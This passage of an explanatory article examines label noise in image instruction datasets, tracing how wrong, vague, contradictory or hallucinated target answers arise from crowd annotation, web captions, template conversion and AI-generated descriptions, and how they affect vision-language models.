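# Label noise in image instruction datasets and its effect on vision-language models

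## What counts as a label in image instruction data

A vision-language model, which many papers call a "multimodal large language model", is a language model that takes images as well as text as input and answers in text. Developers teach such a model to answer questions about pictures by training it on examples, each consisting of an image, an instruction ("What is the woman carrying?") and a target answer, which is the text the model should produce. The biggest open collections hold more than ten million of these examples. Some target answers are false, describe things the image does not show, are too vague to be useful for training, or conflict with the answer to the same question elsewhere in the collection. Researchers call these faults label noise, a term from image classification, where a label is one category name per picture. The term has to be broadened to cover target answers that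 are paragraphs of prose.

### From target answer to training signal

A vision-language model usually has three parts. An image encoder, a network already trained on pictures, converts the image into a series of vectors (lists of numbers). A connector maps those vectors into the space that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image vectors and the instruction as one sequence and writes the answer piece by piece. Liu, Li and colleagues built the early model LLaVA this way (*Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023), with a single matrix as its connector. Zhang, Ni and colleagues kept the layout for Bee-8B (*Bee*, 2025), with a newer encoder, a newer language model and a two-layer connector.

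LLaVA's training had two stages. In the first, the developers froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the connector, using 595,000 captioned images. The caption was the target answer, so a bad caption was a bad label even at this stage. In the second stage, called instruction tuning, they trained the connector and the language model together on 158,000 instructions paired with target answers.

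Both stages have one objective. Text enters and leaves a language model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Write $V$ for the image, $Q$ for the instruction and $a_1, \dots, a_L$ for the tokens of the target answer $A$. The model gives the whole answer the probability

$$p_\theta(A \mid V, Q) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_\theta(a_i \mid V, Q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters that training may change. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

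$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p_\theta(a_i \mid V, Q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}).$$

Lowering the loss means raising the probability of the tokens in the target answer. If the target is "a yellow taxi" and the model gives the three words probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, they contribute 0.11, 1.61 and 0.22 to the loss, so most of the correction goes to "yellow". This happens even if the taxi in the picture is green, because the loss doesn't measure whether the target answer is true.

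Every token of the answer therefore acts as a label. In *Token Cleaning*, Pang, Di and colleagues (2025) make this explicit for text-only models by assigning each token a 0 or a 1. Instruction tokens get 0 and are left out of the loss, while all answer tokens get 1, regardless of quality. They object mostly to training on filler, stock phrases that the model already knows, and much less to training on falsehoods, but false words in the answer also get a 1.

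The formula also conditions each token on the target's own earlier tokens. Suppose a description's first sentence mentions a dog that isn't in the image, and the description later mentions the dog's collar. When the model is trained to predict "collar", the dog is already in the context, which makes the word a sensible continuation.

The label in an instruction example includes the form of the answer as well as its content. LLaVA's loss includes the marker that ends an answer, so the model also learns when to stop. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) lists other conventions that a model picks up from instruction tuning, such as when to say "I don't know". *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes two models that learned the wrong form from their data. InstructBLIP, whose training included many short answers, replied "yes" to a question that ended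 "Please explain in detail." The original LLaVA had seen few short answers and struggled to give them. Adding VQAv2, a large set of questions with brief answers, raised LLaVA's score on MME, a yes/no perception test, from 809.6 to 1197.0. Adding a line to the instruction that asked for a single word or phrase raised it to 1323.8.

A classifier's label is much simpler than a written answer. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid online workers to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures in ten classes. Each label is one of ten words, so a ten-by-ten table can record how often workers gave each label to images of each class. No such table exists for written answers, because "taxi", "cab" and "yellow car" may all be right for the same image, and a hundred-word description may be wrong in a single word.

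It is hard to say what share of a dataset's labels is wrong, because the figure depends on whether the unit is an example, a question-and-answer turn or a token. In *FineVision*, Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) count 24.3 million examples, 88.9 million turns and 9.5 billion answer tokens in their collection. If one answer mentions a dog that is not in the image, the error affects one of the 24.3 million examples, or a few of the 9.5 billion tokens.

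### One photograph, five faults

The faulty training examples in the table are all based on an imagined photograph of a city street. In it, a yellow taxi waits at a red traffic light. Two people cross in front of the taxi, one with a blue umbrella, and a bicycle leans against a bakery window. Each row contains one example, except the contradiction row, which needs two.

| Fault | Instruction | Target answer | What is wrong |
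|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | What colour is the traffic light? | Green. | The light is red. |
| Hallucinated detail | Describe the scene. | Two people cross in front of a yellow taxi while a dog waits outside the bakery. | There is no dog. |
| Vague answer | What is leaning against the bakery window? | An object. | True, but it would fit almost any picture. |
| Contradictory answers | How many people are crossing? / How many pedestrians are in front of the taxi? | Two. / Three. | At most one of them can be right. |
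| Instruction that does not fit the image | What is the total on this receipt? | $14.20. | The picture contains no receipt. |

The answer "green" most resembles a classifier's wrong label because the whole answer is false. It is dangerous because the text alone gives no sign of the error. In *Corrupted but Not Broken* (2025), researchers deliberately produced such answers by prompting a GPT model for replacements that seem plausible without the image and that only the image can refute. The model returned changed option letters for multiple-choice questions, believable wrong answers, conversations with invented objects, and false captions.

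The sentence with the dog is mostly correct, and most of its tokens train the model on accurate information. A hallucinated detail is an object, property or relation that appears in the text but not in the image. *Evian* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 defects for testing tools that audit instruction data. Five concern the image: a wrong attribute, a wrong position, a wrong action, an invented object and a misidentified one. Another five are failures of reasoning, such as a hasty conclusion from a single detail, and four are false statements about the world beyond the picture. An answer that placed the taxi's design in the wrong decade would belong with the last four, and the photograph alone would not reveal the error.

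Whether "An object" is an error depends on the check used. *HalluScope* (2026) turns correct answers into bad ones partly by replacing precise information with misleading vague wording. The image-text check of Jia and colleagues penalizes contradictions but allows omissions, so "An object" would pass with a score at or near that of "A bicycle". The training loss doesn't separate the two answers either, because it raises the probability of "object" as readily as it would have raised that of "bicycle".

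Someone who inspects examples one at a time cannot see a contradiction between them, and removing duplicates does not reliably expose it. Zhang and colleagues dropped an example from their pool only if both its image and its instruction matched those of another example. The two questions about pedestrians are worded differently, so both would stay. If the wording were identical, one would be removed, but the rule does not compare answers, so either one could remain.

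In the receipt example, the instruction itself doesn't match the image. Any target answer that accepts the instruction is unsupported, and only one that points out the mismatch could be right. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example, in which an instruction to "solve the function problem" is attached to a picture of oranges.

Some examples fit more than one category. If an image contains no dog, the question "What breed is the dog?" paired with the answer "A terrier" involves a wrong answer, a hallucinated detail and an ill-fitting instruction.

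### Random and systematic errors

How errors are distributed can matter as much as how many there are. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, set out the standard definitions for a classifier with $K$ classes. Let $y$ be the true label and $\tilde{y}$ the recorded one. Under symmetric noise, every label has the same chance $\delta$ of being wrong, and every wrong class is equally likely:

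$$P(\tilde{y} = j \mid y = i) = \begin{cases} 1 - \delta & \text{if } j = i, \\ \delta/(K-1) & \text{if } j \neq i. \end{cases}$$

In class-conditional noise, the probability of mislabeling can differ between pairs of classes, so trucks may be mislabeled as automobiles more often than as frogs. Instance-dependent noise follows $P(\tilde{y} \mid x, y)$, so the probability of a noisy label $\tilde{y}$ depends on the input $x$ as well as the true label $y$. A blurred truck is then more likely to be mislabeled than a sharp one.

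People produce instance-dependent label noise. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Wei and colleagues, three workers labelled each image, and about 18% of any one worker's labels were wrong. Workers confused trucks and automobiles in roughly 25 to 30% of cases, far more often than they confused other classes. A majority vote among the three workers cut the error rate to 9%. If their errors had been independent and spread evenly across the nine wrong classes, the vote would have cut it to about 6%. We would expect this difference if workers tended to give the same images the same wrong labels.

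Asking more annotators removes random errors faster than systematic ones. A model can also learn systematic errors, because something in the image or the question predicts them. If annotators label every distant traffic light green, for example, the model can learn to answer "green" whenever a traffic light is small and far away.

Islam and colleagues tested whether the source of label errors makes a practical difference. They degraded clean images with blur, noise, low contrast and similar damage, then had a pool of classifiers label them. Low contrast hid a dog's fur and snout, making the label "cat" plausible, and speckle closed the top of a handwritten 4, making it resemble a 9. Co-Teaching and DivideMix, two popular methods for training on noisy labels, failed on some of these datasets in ways they did not when fallible raters produced noise at comparable rates. These small classification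 tasks are very different from written answers, but the results are a good reason to distrust an error percentage reported without the source of the errors.

In instruction data, label errors can also depend on the question. *Learning What to Trust in Multimodal Learning under Noisy Supervision* (2026) simulates annotators who use only some of the inputs, by assigning each example a random combination of inputs before generating its wrong label. For example, an annotator might read "What colour is the taxi?" and type "yellow" without looking at the image, which gives the right answer for a yellow taxi but the wrong one for a green taxi.

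### Where the answers come from, and how they travel

Target answers come mainly from three sources. Paid online workers wrote the questions and answers in crowd-labelled datasets such as VQAv2. Web pages supply captions and whole question-and-answer pairs, as in VisualWebInstruct. AI models write answers in bulk. For example, a text-only GPT-4 wrote the 158,000 examples in LLaVA-Instruct from captions and object positions, without the images.

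Most large collections reuse existing datasets. The training mixture for LLaVA-1.5 has 665,000 examples, of which 158,000 are from LLaVA-Instruct and 83,000 are from VQAv2. FineVision, which merges more than 200 sources, also includes both sets, with 157,710 examples from LLaVA-Instruct and 82,772 from VQAv2. Honey-Data-15M, which was used to train Bee-8B, began as a pool of 24 million examples from community datasets, several of which were already compilations.

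Converting an existing dataset into instruction data carries over its annotation errors. Wiedmann and colleagues had reviewers check samples from each source to make sure the conversion preserved the original annotations. This is a sound check on the conversion, but it leaves mistakes in the original annotations uncorrected. The conversion may also reword those mistakes. It turns a spatial annotation such as "cat left of dog" into a yes/no question with varied phrasing, so if the cat was really on the right, searching for the original text would not find the error. LLaVA-Instruct adds another step at the start of this process, because GPT-4 could generate dialogue based on a mistake in a human caption.

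In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) mapped how text-only training datasets inherit data from one another. They started from 83 widely used datasets, traced their sources recursively, and arrived at 430 datasets with 971 such links between them. One dataset, Caco-1.3M, took in 37.95% of the problems in the mathematics benchmark Omni-Math through its source datasets, although its makers never included the benchmark directly. They looked for duplicates and leaked test questions and did not count wrong answers. But wrong answers can spread through the same copying, and correcting the original dataset fixes its descendants only if someone rebuilds them.

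## How human and web annotations become wrong, vague or contradictory

Most human annotations in instruction data were made before instruction tuning existed. Workers typed short answers to train models that pick from a list of common answers, and they outlined objects to train object detectors. Website owners wrote captions for their visitors. An annotation can serve its original purpose well and still be a bad target answer, and carelessness is a minor cause of such problems.

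### Ten answers to one question

VQAv2 grew out of an earlier dataset called VQA. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, showed online workers a picture and asked for a question that would stump a smart robot but that any person could easily answer. They collected three questions per image, and ten other workers answered each one. The instructions were to answer with "a brief phrase and not a complete sentence" and to leave out opinions. Each worker also stated whether they thought their answer was correct (yes, maybe or no). About 89% of the answers were a single word, and a model trained on them learns to give short answers as well as learning the content.

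The question writers for the original VQA dataset could see the picture, which skewed the answers. They asked about clock towers in pictures that had them, so always answering "yes" to questions that began "Do you see a" earned 87% accuracy. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, built VQAv2 to correct this. Workers saw an existing question, its answer and 24 photographs similar to the original, and had to pick a photograph for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. They reported that this was impossible for 22% of the questions. For the rest, ten new workers answered the question about the chosen photograph, and their most common answer became the official one.

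Goyal and colleagues asked a worker to pick a new photograph that would change the answer to a question about the original, then had ten people answer the question for the new photograph. In about 9% of cases, their most common answer was the same as for the original. Goyal and colleagues attribute this to either disagreement between people or a mistake by the worker who picked the photograph.

Annotators often give different answers to the same question about an image. In *Visual Question*, Gurari and Grauman (2016) compared ten workers' answers to each of 369,861 questions about photographs in the first VQA dataset, ignoring differences in capitals, punctuation and articles. All ten workers agreed on 54% of yes/no questions, 35% of questions answered with a number and 22% of the rest. For clip art scenes, all ten agreed on 65% of the number questions. Gurari and Grauman suspect that counting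 is easier in simple pictures with few objects.

### What a single target leaves out

VQA's scoring rule makes room for disagreement when a model takes the test. If $n_a$ of the ten workers gave the answer $a$, a model that gives it scores

$$\text{accuracy}(a) = \min\left(\frac{n_a}{3},\, 1\right),$$

so three matching workers are enough for full marks. By this rule, people who saw the picture scored 83.3% overall, but only 21.5% on questions that began with "why".

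Training usually keeps just one answer. *Rethinking LLM-Guided Visual Question Answering* (2026) describes the step for OK-VQA, a set of questions that call for outside knowledge. A script puts the answers in lower case, strips the punctuation and takes the most frequent one:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \operatorname{count}(a).$$

Taking a vote among workers turns the answers "dog", "a dog", "dog", "puppy" and "dog" into "dog", a good target, and also removes isolated mistakes. But Lan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Uncertainty-Aware Data Selection and Automatic Labeling in Visual Question Answering*, object that voting discards both the other answers and the workers' confidence. Six workers who answered "beagle" but marked "maybe" would produce the same target as six who were sure.

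The vote is least reliable when the winner has little support. Gurari and Grauman give the example "Why is the woman's head blurry?" The ten answers, which include "photoshop", "ghost", "movement" and "underage", are all different, so the target depends on how the script breaks ties. No two workers gave the same answer for only 1% of the questions, and no three did for 5%. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) uses a milder and more useful category, calling an official answer disputed when fewer than half of the ten annotators gave it.

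A training target can also keep the proportions of the annotators' answers. *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?* (Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari, 2019) describes a question with seven votes for "pillows", two for "blanket" and one for "sheets". A classifier with a fixed list of answers can train directly on 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, but an instruction example normally holds only one answer. A developer could repeat the example with a different answer each time, but the dataset would then contain contradictory answers.

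Close votes can produce contradictions by chance, even when no worker makes a mistake. Suppose 60% of workers would say that a picture looks scary. If ten workers vote and a coin toss breaks ties, the official answer is "no" about 27% of the time. If the dataset has two wordings of the question, each with its own ten workers, the two official answers conflict with probability $2 \times 0.27 \times 0.73$, or about 39%.

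### Why people disagree

Bhattacharya and colleagues studied 44,955 questions whose ten answers were not all identical to find out why the answers differed. A third of the questions came from VQAv2, and the rest came from VizWiz, a dataset of photographs that blind people took with their phones and asked about. For each question, five workers chose all the reasons they thought applied from a list of nine, and a reason counted if at least two workers chose it. The table shows six of the nine reasons.

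| Reason | Example | Share of questions with differing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | The baby elephants are "right", "on the grass" or "next to mom and dad" | 81.3% |
| Differing detail | "plane" and "Boeing" | 72.9% |
| Synonyms | "round" and "circular" | 68.3% |
| Difficult question | Counting the sheep in a field full of them | About 12% in VQAv2, 3% in VizWiz |
| Poor image | Out of focus | 2.6% in VQAv2, 23.8% in VizWiz |
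| Careless answer | A useless reply to a simple question | 1.1% |

The shares total far more than 100% because most questions had several reasons, most often three. Careless answers, which crowdsourcing researchers have studied a great deal, are the rarest of the nine reasons, so screening out bad workers would fix very little here.

When the most common answer becomes the target, synonyms do little harm because either word is right. Differences in detail do more harm, because even careful annotators can end up producing a vague answer. Those who answer specifically may choose different terms and split their votes, while the rest agree on a general word. If four workers type "plane", three type "Boeing" and three type "Boeing 747", the target is "plane", although six of the ten were more precise.

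*Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?* (2022) traces ambiguity more often to the wording of questions than to what annotators know. Bhattacharya and colleagues likewise point to long, confusing questions in VQAv2 and to some that seem designed to trick a robot. But people can still be talking about the same thing when they answer an ambiguous question. *VQA Therapy* (Chen, Anjum and Gurari, 2023) tested this by having workers outline the part of the image that each answer refers to.

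One study found that about 36% of questions in VizWiz and VQAv2 have two or more answers that at least two workers gave. After filtering, which removed any answer that a checker called incorrect, among others, 5,825 of these questions remained. Sometimes the remaining answers pointed to different regions of the image, such as "cabinets" and "hood" for a question about what is above the cooktop. This happened in 22% of the VizWiz questions but only 7% of those from VQAv2, so two valid answers to a VQAv2 question usually describe the same thing in different words. The study can't show how often the most common answer is false, because it excluded answers that the checkers thought were wrong.

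### Objects that nobody labelled

VQA's photographs come from COCO (Common Objects in Context), which also supplied the captions and object positions behind LLaVA-Instruct. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, chose 91 everyday categories and annotated 328,000 images in three steps. First, eight workers per image went through 11 groups of categories, such as animals. If they saw any animals, they dragged an icon for each kind onto one example of it. A category counted as present if any of the eight workers marked it. Next, eight workers marked the individual objects of each category, each marking up to ten. Finally, one worker traced each object's outline, and three to five others judged the outline.

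COCO used eight workers to catch as many objects as possible, but some still go unlabelled. The simplest reason is that COCO has no category for them, so a broom or a coin gets no label even when it is clearly visible. *unMORE* (2025) reports an exhaustive relabelling of COCO's 5,000 validation images, which added 10,336 objects to the original 36,781. The added objects include some from 197 new categories and some from the old categories that the first annotators had missed.

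Within the listed categories, all eight workers can miss a small object, and the limit of ten can leave some of the fruit in a full bowl unmarked. Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO*, inspected thousands of outlines and found missing apples and donuts, and several bananas inside one outline. Their repaired training set has 1,093,027 objects, 27% more than COCO's 860,001. Most of the change comes from LVIS, a later and more thorough annotation of the same photographs. The increase was 11% in the validation set, the only set they checked by hand.

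Neither percentage is the rate of false "no" answers. One more apple in the bowl changes the answer to "How many apples are there?" but leaves "Is there an apple?" alone. For a false "no", the annotators must have missed every apple in the picture. Suppose that a category is really present in a share $\pi$ of the images someone asks about, and that annotators miss it completely in a share $m$ of those. If they never mark an object that isn't there, the share of "no" answers that are false is

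$$\frac{\pi m}{\pi m + 1 - \pi}.$$

If $m$ is 10% and $\pi$ is 1%, as it might be for giraffes in street scenes, only 0.1% of the "no" answers are false. If $\pi$ is 50%, as it might be for bicycles, the share rises to 9%. Questions about objects that would fit the scene are useful for training because a model can't answer them without looking at the image, but they are also the questions for which unlabelled objects produce the highest share of false "no" answers.

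COCO also contains contradictions. Singh and colleagues found 410 pairs of nearly identical outlines in the validation set, often with different labels for the same object. One calf is labeled both a cow and a sheep, and one armchair is labeled both a chair and a couch. A script that turns these labels into questions and answers would produce an answer confirming that the image of the calf contains a sheep.

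Relabelling also introduces inconsistencies. *Benchmarking a Benchmark* (2023) describes Sama-COCO, for which annotators went back over all 123,287 training and validation images. They split many clusters into separate objects and added many small and medium-sized ones, even though the instructions told them to ignore small objects. Some annotators took this instruction to mean deleting the existing labels for small objects, while others left those labels in place. Whether a small object is labelled may therefore depend on who reviewed the image.

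### Text that came with the picture

Dataset builders can take image descriptions from web pages instead of commissioning them. One common source is alt text, a line in the page's code that screen readers read aloud and browsers display if the image fails to load. Alt text should describe the picture, but a shop may fill it with a product code, a site owner may fill it with search terms, and publishing software may copy in the file name. The imagined street photograph with the taxi and the bakery might well have the alt text "Best croissants in town", which would be useless as a target answer to "Describe the scene".

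Text beside a picture on a web page describes it poorly because writers rarely repeat what readers can see. A news caption gives the names, the date and the occasion, which the pixels usually don't reveal. An article about taxi fares may use a stock photograph from another city. Training on such text rewards a model for stating things it can't see. If a page has several pictures, a script that pairs each one with the nearest paragraph can also mismatch them.

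Even a caption written only to describe an image leaves a lot out. Agrawal and colleagues had people answer VQA questions with different amounts of information. People scored 40.8% with the question alone, 57.5% with a human-written caption (on a sample of 3,000 questions), and 83.3% with the image. The caption closed about two fifths of the gap between having only the question and having the image, and alt text written for search engines presumably closes less.

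### From an old label to a new answer

An outline or a class name has to be turned into a question and an answer before it can be used as instruction data. Wiedmann and colleagues did this with template scripts, which wrapped captions in requests such as "Describe this image" and turned class labels and detections into decision questions. Their reviewers sent a conversion back when they found missed fields or brittle templates. Missed fields are more dangerous because the resulting text can read perfectly well, while brittle templates often produce visibly odd text.

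LVIS has fields of this kind. It covers 1,203 categories, too many to check in every image. Singh and colleagues explain that each image therefore has one list of categories that annotators labelled and another of categories they verified as absent. All other categories are unverified. A separate flag marks the nearly 9% of image-category pairs in which annotators did not label every instance. Suppose the street photograph had the record below, and a script read only the list of labelled objects.

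| Entry in the record | What the annotators established | Example that the script writes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella: one labelled, complete | There is exactly one | How many umbrellas are there? One. | True |
| Traffic light: one labelled, flagged as incomplete | There is at least one | How many traffic lights are there? One. | Possibly false |
| Boat: verified as absent | There is none | Is there a boat? No. | True |
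| Bicycle: unverified | Nothing | Is there a bicycle? No. | False |

Nobody checked for bicycles when labelling the image, so the one leaning against the bakery window has no label. The script finds no "bicycle" among the labelled objects and returns zero, as it does for "boat". The template turns zero into "No". A rewording step then varies the question and may expand the answer to "No, there is no bicycle in this scene." The missing label has become a false answer in the training data.

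Where a source provides confidence scores, Wiedmann and colleagues keep them in a metadata field next to the conversation. Anyone who filters the data can use them, but a worker's "maybe" affects the model only if someone uses it to drop the example, change its weight or rewrite the answer.

A template can also require more information than the label contains. ImageNet, a large classification dataset, has one category name per picture. Guo reports that people who relabelled its validation images found 11.1% of the labels wrong and labelled several objects in a further 30% of the images. With the template "What is in this picture?", the answers for that 30% are incomplete, even though the original labels were right.

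Converting existing datasets into instruction data takes more skill than one might expect. For *Vision-Flan* (2024), 21 computer science graduate students signed up to process datasets and write instructions for them. After a tutorial, each had three days to convert three datasets, then two days to correct them after receiving feedback. Two PhD students reviewed the results case by case and accepted seven of the 21 students.

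### Several questions, one answer

Some examples contain several questions but only one answer. VizWiz users sometimes ask this way. Chen and colleagues quote one who asked for a TV's size, model number and brand, and what was on the screen, all in one question. Ten workers may answer different parts, and the vote then selects the part most of them chose. Chen and colleagues removed such questions from their study.

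Reference answers to exam problems can be incomplete. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SFT-to-RL*, collected problems from public multimodal reasoning datasets, including LLaVA-CoT, OpenVLThinker and We-Math 2.0. They found that a "non-trivial fraction" had several sub-questions under one image but only one reference answer, though they give no exact share. For example, a geometry problem might ask for (a) an angle and (b) the length of a side, but give only "5", the correct answer to part (b), as the reference answer. That answer is incomplete for the whole problem, and a reader who assumes it belongs to part (a) will think it is wrong.

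Wang and colleagues gave a model the full problem and its reference answer, had it identify the matching sub-question, and discarded the others. This should work well when only one sub-question could have that answer. But if the answer to one is 30 degrees and the answer to another is 30 centimetres, a reference answer of "30" without a unit matches both, and the model has to guess which to keep.

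The order of the steps also matters because Wang and colleagues next had Gemini 3 Flash write full solutions and compared each final answer with the reference. When the answers differed, the researchers sent the problem back to the model with the reference answer as a guide. If that reference belonged to a different sub-question, this step would push the model to write a fluent argument for a wrong answer.

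## How AI-written answers add false details

A language model can write false target answers even when every human annotation it starts from is correct. Since 2023, developers have used models to write target answers, at first by the hundred thousand and soon by the million, because having people write them is slow and expensive. Later datasets followed the approach of LLaVA-Instruct, which was written by a model that received no images.

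### Describing a picture from a list

*Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023) explains that researchers had no strong image-reading model available in early 2023. Liu and colleagues therefore turned COCO photographs into text. The text for each photograph contained human captions and a list of object boxes. Each box was a category name followed by four numbers, which gave the object's left, top, right and bottom edges as fractions of the picture's width and height. ChatGPT read these coordinates poorly, but GPT-4 read them better.

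The resulting dataset contained 58,000 conversations, 23,000 long descriptions and 77,000 answers to reasoning questions. In the prompt for conversations, the researchers told the model that it was "seeing a single image" and asked it to answer in that tone. They wanted questions about counts, actions and relative positions, but only ones that could be answered definitively from the image. The model couldn't apply that rule because it didn't have the image. In one of the researchers' sample conversations, someone asks whether any other people are visible, and the answer is that there is only one skier. The closest caption, "a single person skiing by an area with a lot of bushes", doesn't rule out other people who aren't skiing.

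### The luggage in the garage

Liu and colleagues print the captions, boxes and answers for a photograph of people loading a black SUV in an underground garage. The boxes cover three people, two backpacks, two suitcases, a bicycle and four cars, the largest of which is the SUV. The table compares parts of the long description with the captions and boxes, with unsupported words in bold.

| In the description | In the input | Verdict |
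|---|---|---|
| The SUV is black | One caption mentions a black vehicle, another an SUV | Supported |
| A backpack is near the **left rear wheel** | A backpack box lies just below the SUV's box. Nothing mentions a wheel or which way the SUV faces | Plausible addition |
| A suitcase is near the **center** of the parking area | The box is at the far left, between 10% and 17% of the picture's width | Probably false |
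| One of the other cars is behind the SUV and slightly to the **left** | All three other cars are centered to the right of the SUV's box | False, if the boxes are right |
| There are two backpacks and **two** suitcases | One backpack box and one suitcase box nearly coincide | Probably one bag counted twice |

The wheel may well be there, since the backpack seems to be on the ground beside an SUV. But nothing in GPT-4's input confirmed it, and the sentence reads exactly like those the boxes support. The car on the left is a more serious error because it contradicts the input. Someone with the list of boxes can catch it in a minute, but the training example contains only the photograph and a fluent paragraph.

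The extra suitcase probably came from a COCO annotator who gave one bag two labels, much as others labelled one calf both a cow and a sheep. The backpack and suitcase boxes overlap on 95% of the area they cover together. GPT-4 treated the two labels as two pieces of luggage. Its reasoning answer for the photograph also mentions "multiple suitcases and backpacks" and concludes that the group has a lot to pack. That conclusion may be right, because the captions also mention plenty of luggage, but part of the evidence given for it is a bag that probably doesn't exist.

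### Why the same details keep coming back

A language model that can't see the picture fills gaps with details that usually appear in similar scenes. In *HalluciDoctor*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2023) found some hallucinated detail in roughly a third of LLaVA-Instruct's sentences. They also noticed that the invented objects tend to be ones that often appear alongside the real ones, as cars do with roads.

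Other researchers have deliberately produced the kind of errors that text-only generation had introduced by accident. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (2025) describes how to spoil one sentence of a good description, to create bad answers that can be set against good ones in training. A program looks up which objects often occur with those in the other sentences and picks one that the image does not contain. It puts the object into a short opening such as "A dog appears", and a vision-language model completes the sentence from the text alone.

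Some arithmetic shows how these errors differ from random ones. Suppose a writer without the image mentions a traffic light in a share $q$ of street scenes, and that a share $r$ of those scenes really has one. The writer's choice can't depend on whether the light is there, so the share of mentions that are false is

$$\frac{q(1-r)}{qr + q(1-r)} = 1 - r.$$

Suppose an AI writer mentions traffic lights only in street scenes, and does so whether or not the image shows one. If 70% of the street scenes have a traffic light, 30% of the mentions will be false, however often the writer makes them. A model trained on these answers can predict the words "traffic light" from the street alone, and checking the image for a light would not improve its predictions.

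### Giving the writer more text

One remedy is to describe the picture more fully to the text-only model. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) used photographs from Visual Genome, a dataset with about 21 captioned regions per image. They told GPT-4 that heavily overlapping boxes might be the same object, which could have prevented the extra suitcase. They also limited answers to 30 words to leave less room for invention, and dropped questions about facial expressions because the region captions don't record them. Ten annotators then checked 500 examples and found that 91% of the instructions suited the image. They judged 85% of the answers acceptable, so some still failed even though GPT-4 had far more text per image than for LLaVA-Instruct.

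Text-only generation works better for documents, since software can transcribe most of what a reader would ask about. *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024) describes Docmatix, a dataset built this way. Its creators had Phi-3-small, a small text-only model, write questions and answers from transcriptions of 1.3 million PDF files, using five different prompts for variety. The dataset has 2.4 million page images and 9.5 million question-and-answer pairs.

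Two filters discarded 15% of the generated pairs as incorrect, or about 1.7 million. One searched for patterns typical of program code, and the other removed answers containing the word "unanswerable". Neither compared an answer with its document, so the 15% is not an error rate. A wrong total copied from the neighbouring column of an invoice would pass both filters, and some of the discarded pairs may have been fine, because "unanswerable" can be a correct response to a bad question.

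A Hungarian dataset built in a similar way shows how much such a figure depends on the filters. *Synthetic Document Question Answering in Hungarian* (2025) removed 31,911 question-answer pairs, or 34%, and kept 62,022. The filters removed a pair if the page had too little text, or if the question shared too few phrases with the page, was in the wrong language, or repeated another question. Again, none of the filters tested whether the answer was right.

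Docmatix was still useful. Florence-2, a 700-million-parameter model, scored 60.1 on DocVQA, a test of reading documents, after training on DocVQA's own examples. It scored 71.4 when researchers first trained it on 4% of Docmatix's pairs. DocVQA has only about 40,000 pairs, so adding many mostly correct examples can apparently outweigh the harm from a fair number of bad ones.

### When the writer has the image

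In late 2023, GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, made it unnecessary to generate answers from text alone. ShareGPT4V and ALLaVA used it to write long captions. In *To See is to Believe*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2023) built LVIS-Instruct4V by giving GPT-4V 110,000 COCO photographs with the more thorough LVIS bounding boxes and having it write a conversation and a description for each photograph.

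The LVIS-Instruct4V paper compares its answers with older ones from LLaVA-Instruct, including a pair about a street scene with traffic lights. In the LLaVA-Instruct answer, GPT-4 described the signal as green. COCO's boxes don't record colour, so GPT-4 was guessing unless a caption mentioned it. The LVIS-Instruct4V answer describes several traffic lights at various intersections but gives no colour. This makes it less likely to be false, but also closer to the vague answers that teach a model little.

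Wang and colleagues also replaced LLaVA-Instruct with the new conversations in the training mixture of LLaVA-1.5. The smaller model's score on MM-Vet, a test with open-ended answers, rose from 30.5 to 34.6. Its score on POPE, a test with questions about whether particular objects are in a picture, fell from 85.9 to 84.0. The two datasets differ in length, style and choice of questions as well as in accuracy, so neither change can be attributed to accuracy alone.

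*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) compared nine models from 2017 to 2025 on 200 images, half from COCO and half film stills of complicated social situations. The recent models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, almost never missed, misnamed or invented an important object. However, the researchers had asked for a single sentence and told the models to leave out objects that don't help explain the scene, while prompts in instruction data usually call for longer descriptions that include such objects.

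Longer descriptions contain more errors. In *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026), models described 2,000 images in detail and annotators checked each sentence. They found errors in 26.6% of the ShareGPT4V captioner's sentences and 6.5% of GPT-5's. If errors were independent, 79% of five-sentence descriptions from the ShareGPT4V captioner and 29% of those from GPT-5 would contain at least one. The true shares are probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in difficult images.

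The sentence-level error rates may understate the problem for training data, though, because Saito and colleagues excluded sentences that annotators couldn't judge, such as those about smells or wind. Such sentences make bad target answers, even if they may be harmless in conversation.

Errors in attributes such as colour and texture were the most common for many of the models. Errors in reading text were the rarest, with nearly 500 cases. That count is weak evidence of how well models read, because it doesn't include how often they tried. A model can skip small print when writing a caption, but not when answering a question about a receipt.

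Even when given the image, models sometimes add details that are likely but not visible. *LAION-SG* (2024), a dataset of objects and relations labelled by GPT-4o, has an example in which one earring is visible and the other is hidden, and GPT-4o labelled both. A check of 100 annotations found invented objects in about 1%, or roughly one annotation. GPT-4o also mistook an umbrella for a stick and misjudged who was looking at whom. *VoCap* (2025) checked automatic captions for 50 objects in videos and found that 12.0% of the object names and 12.4% of the described properties were wrong. Some captions described the person wearing a garment instead of the garment.

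### An audit in five languages

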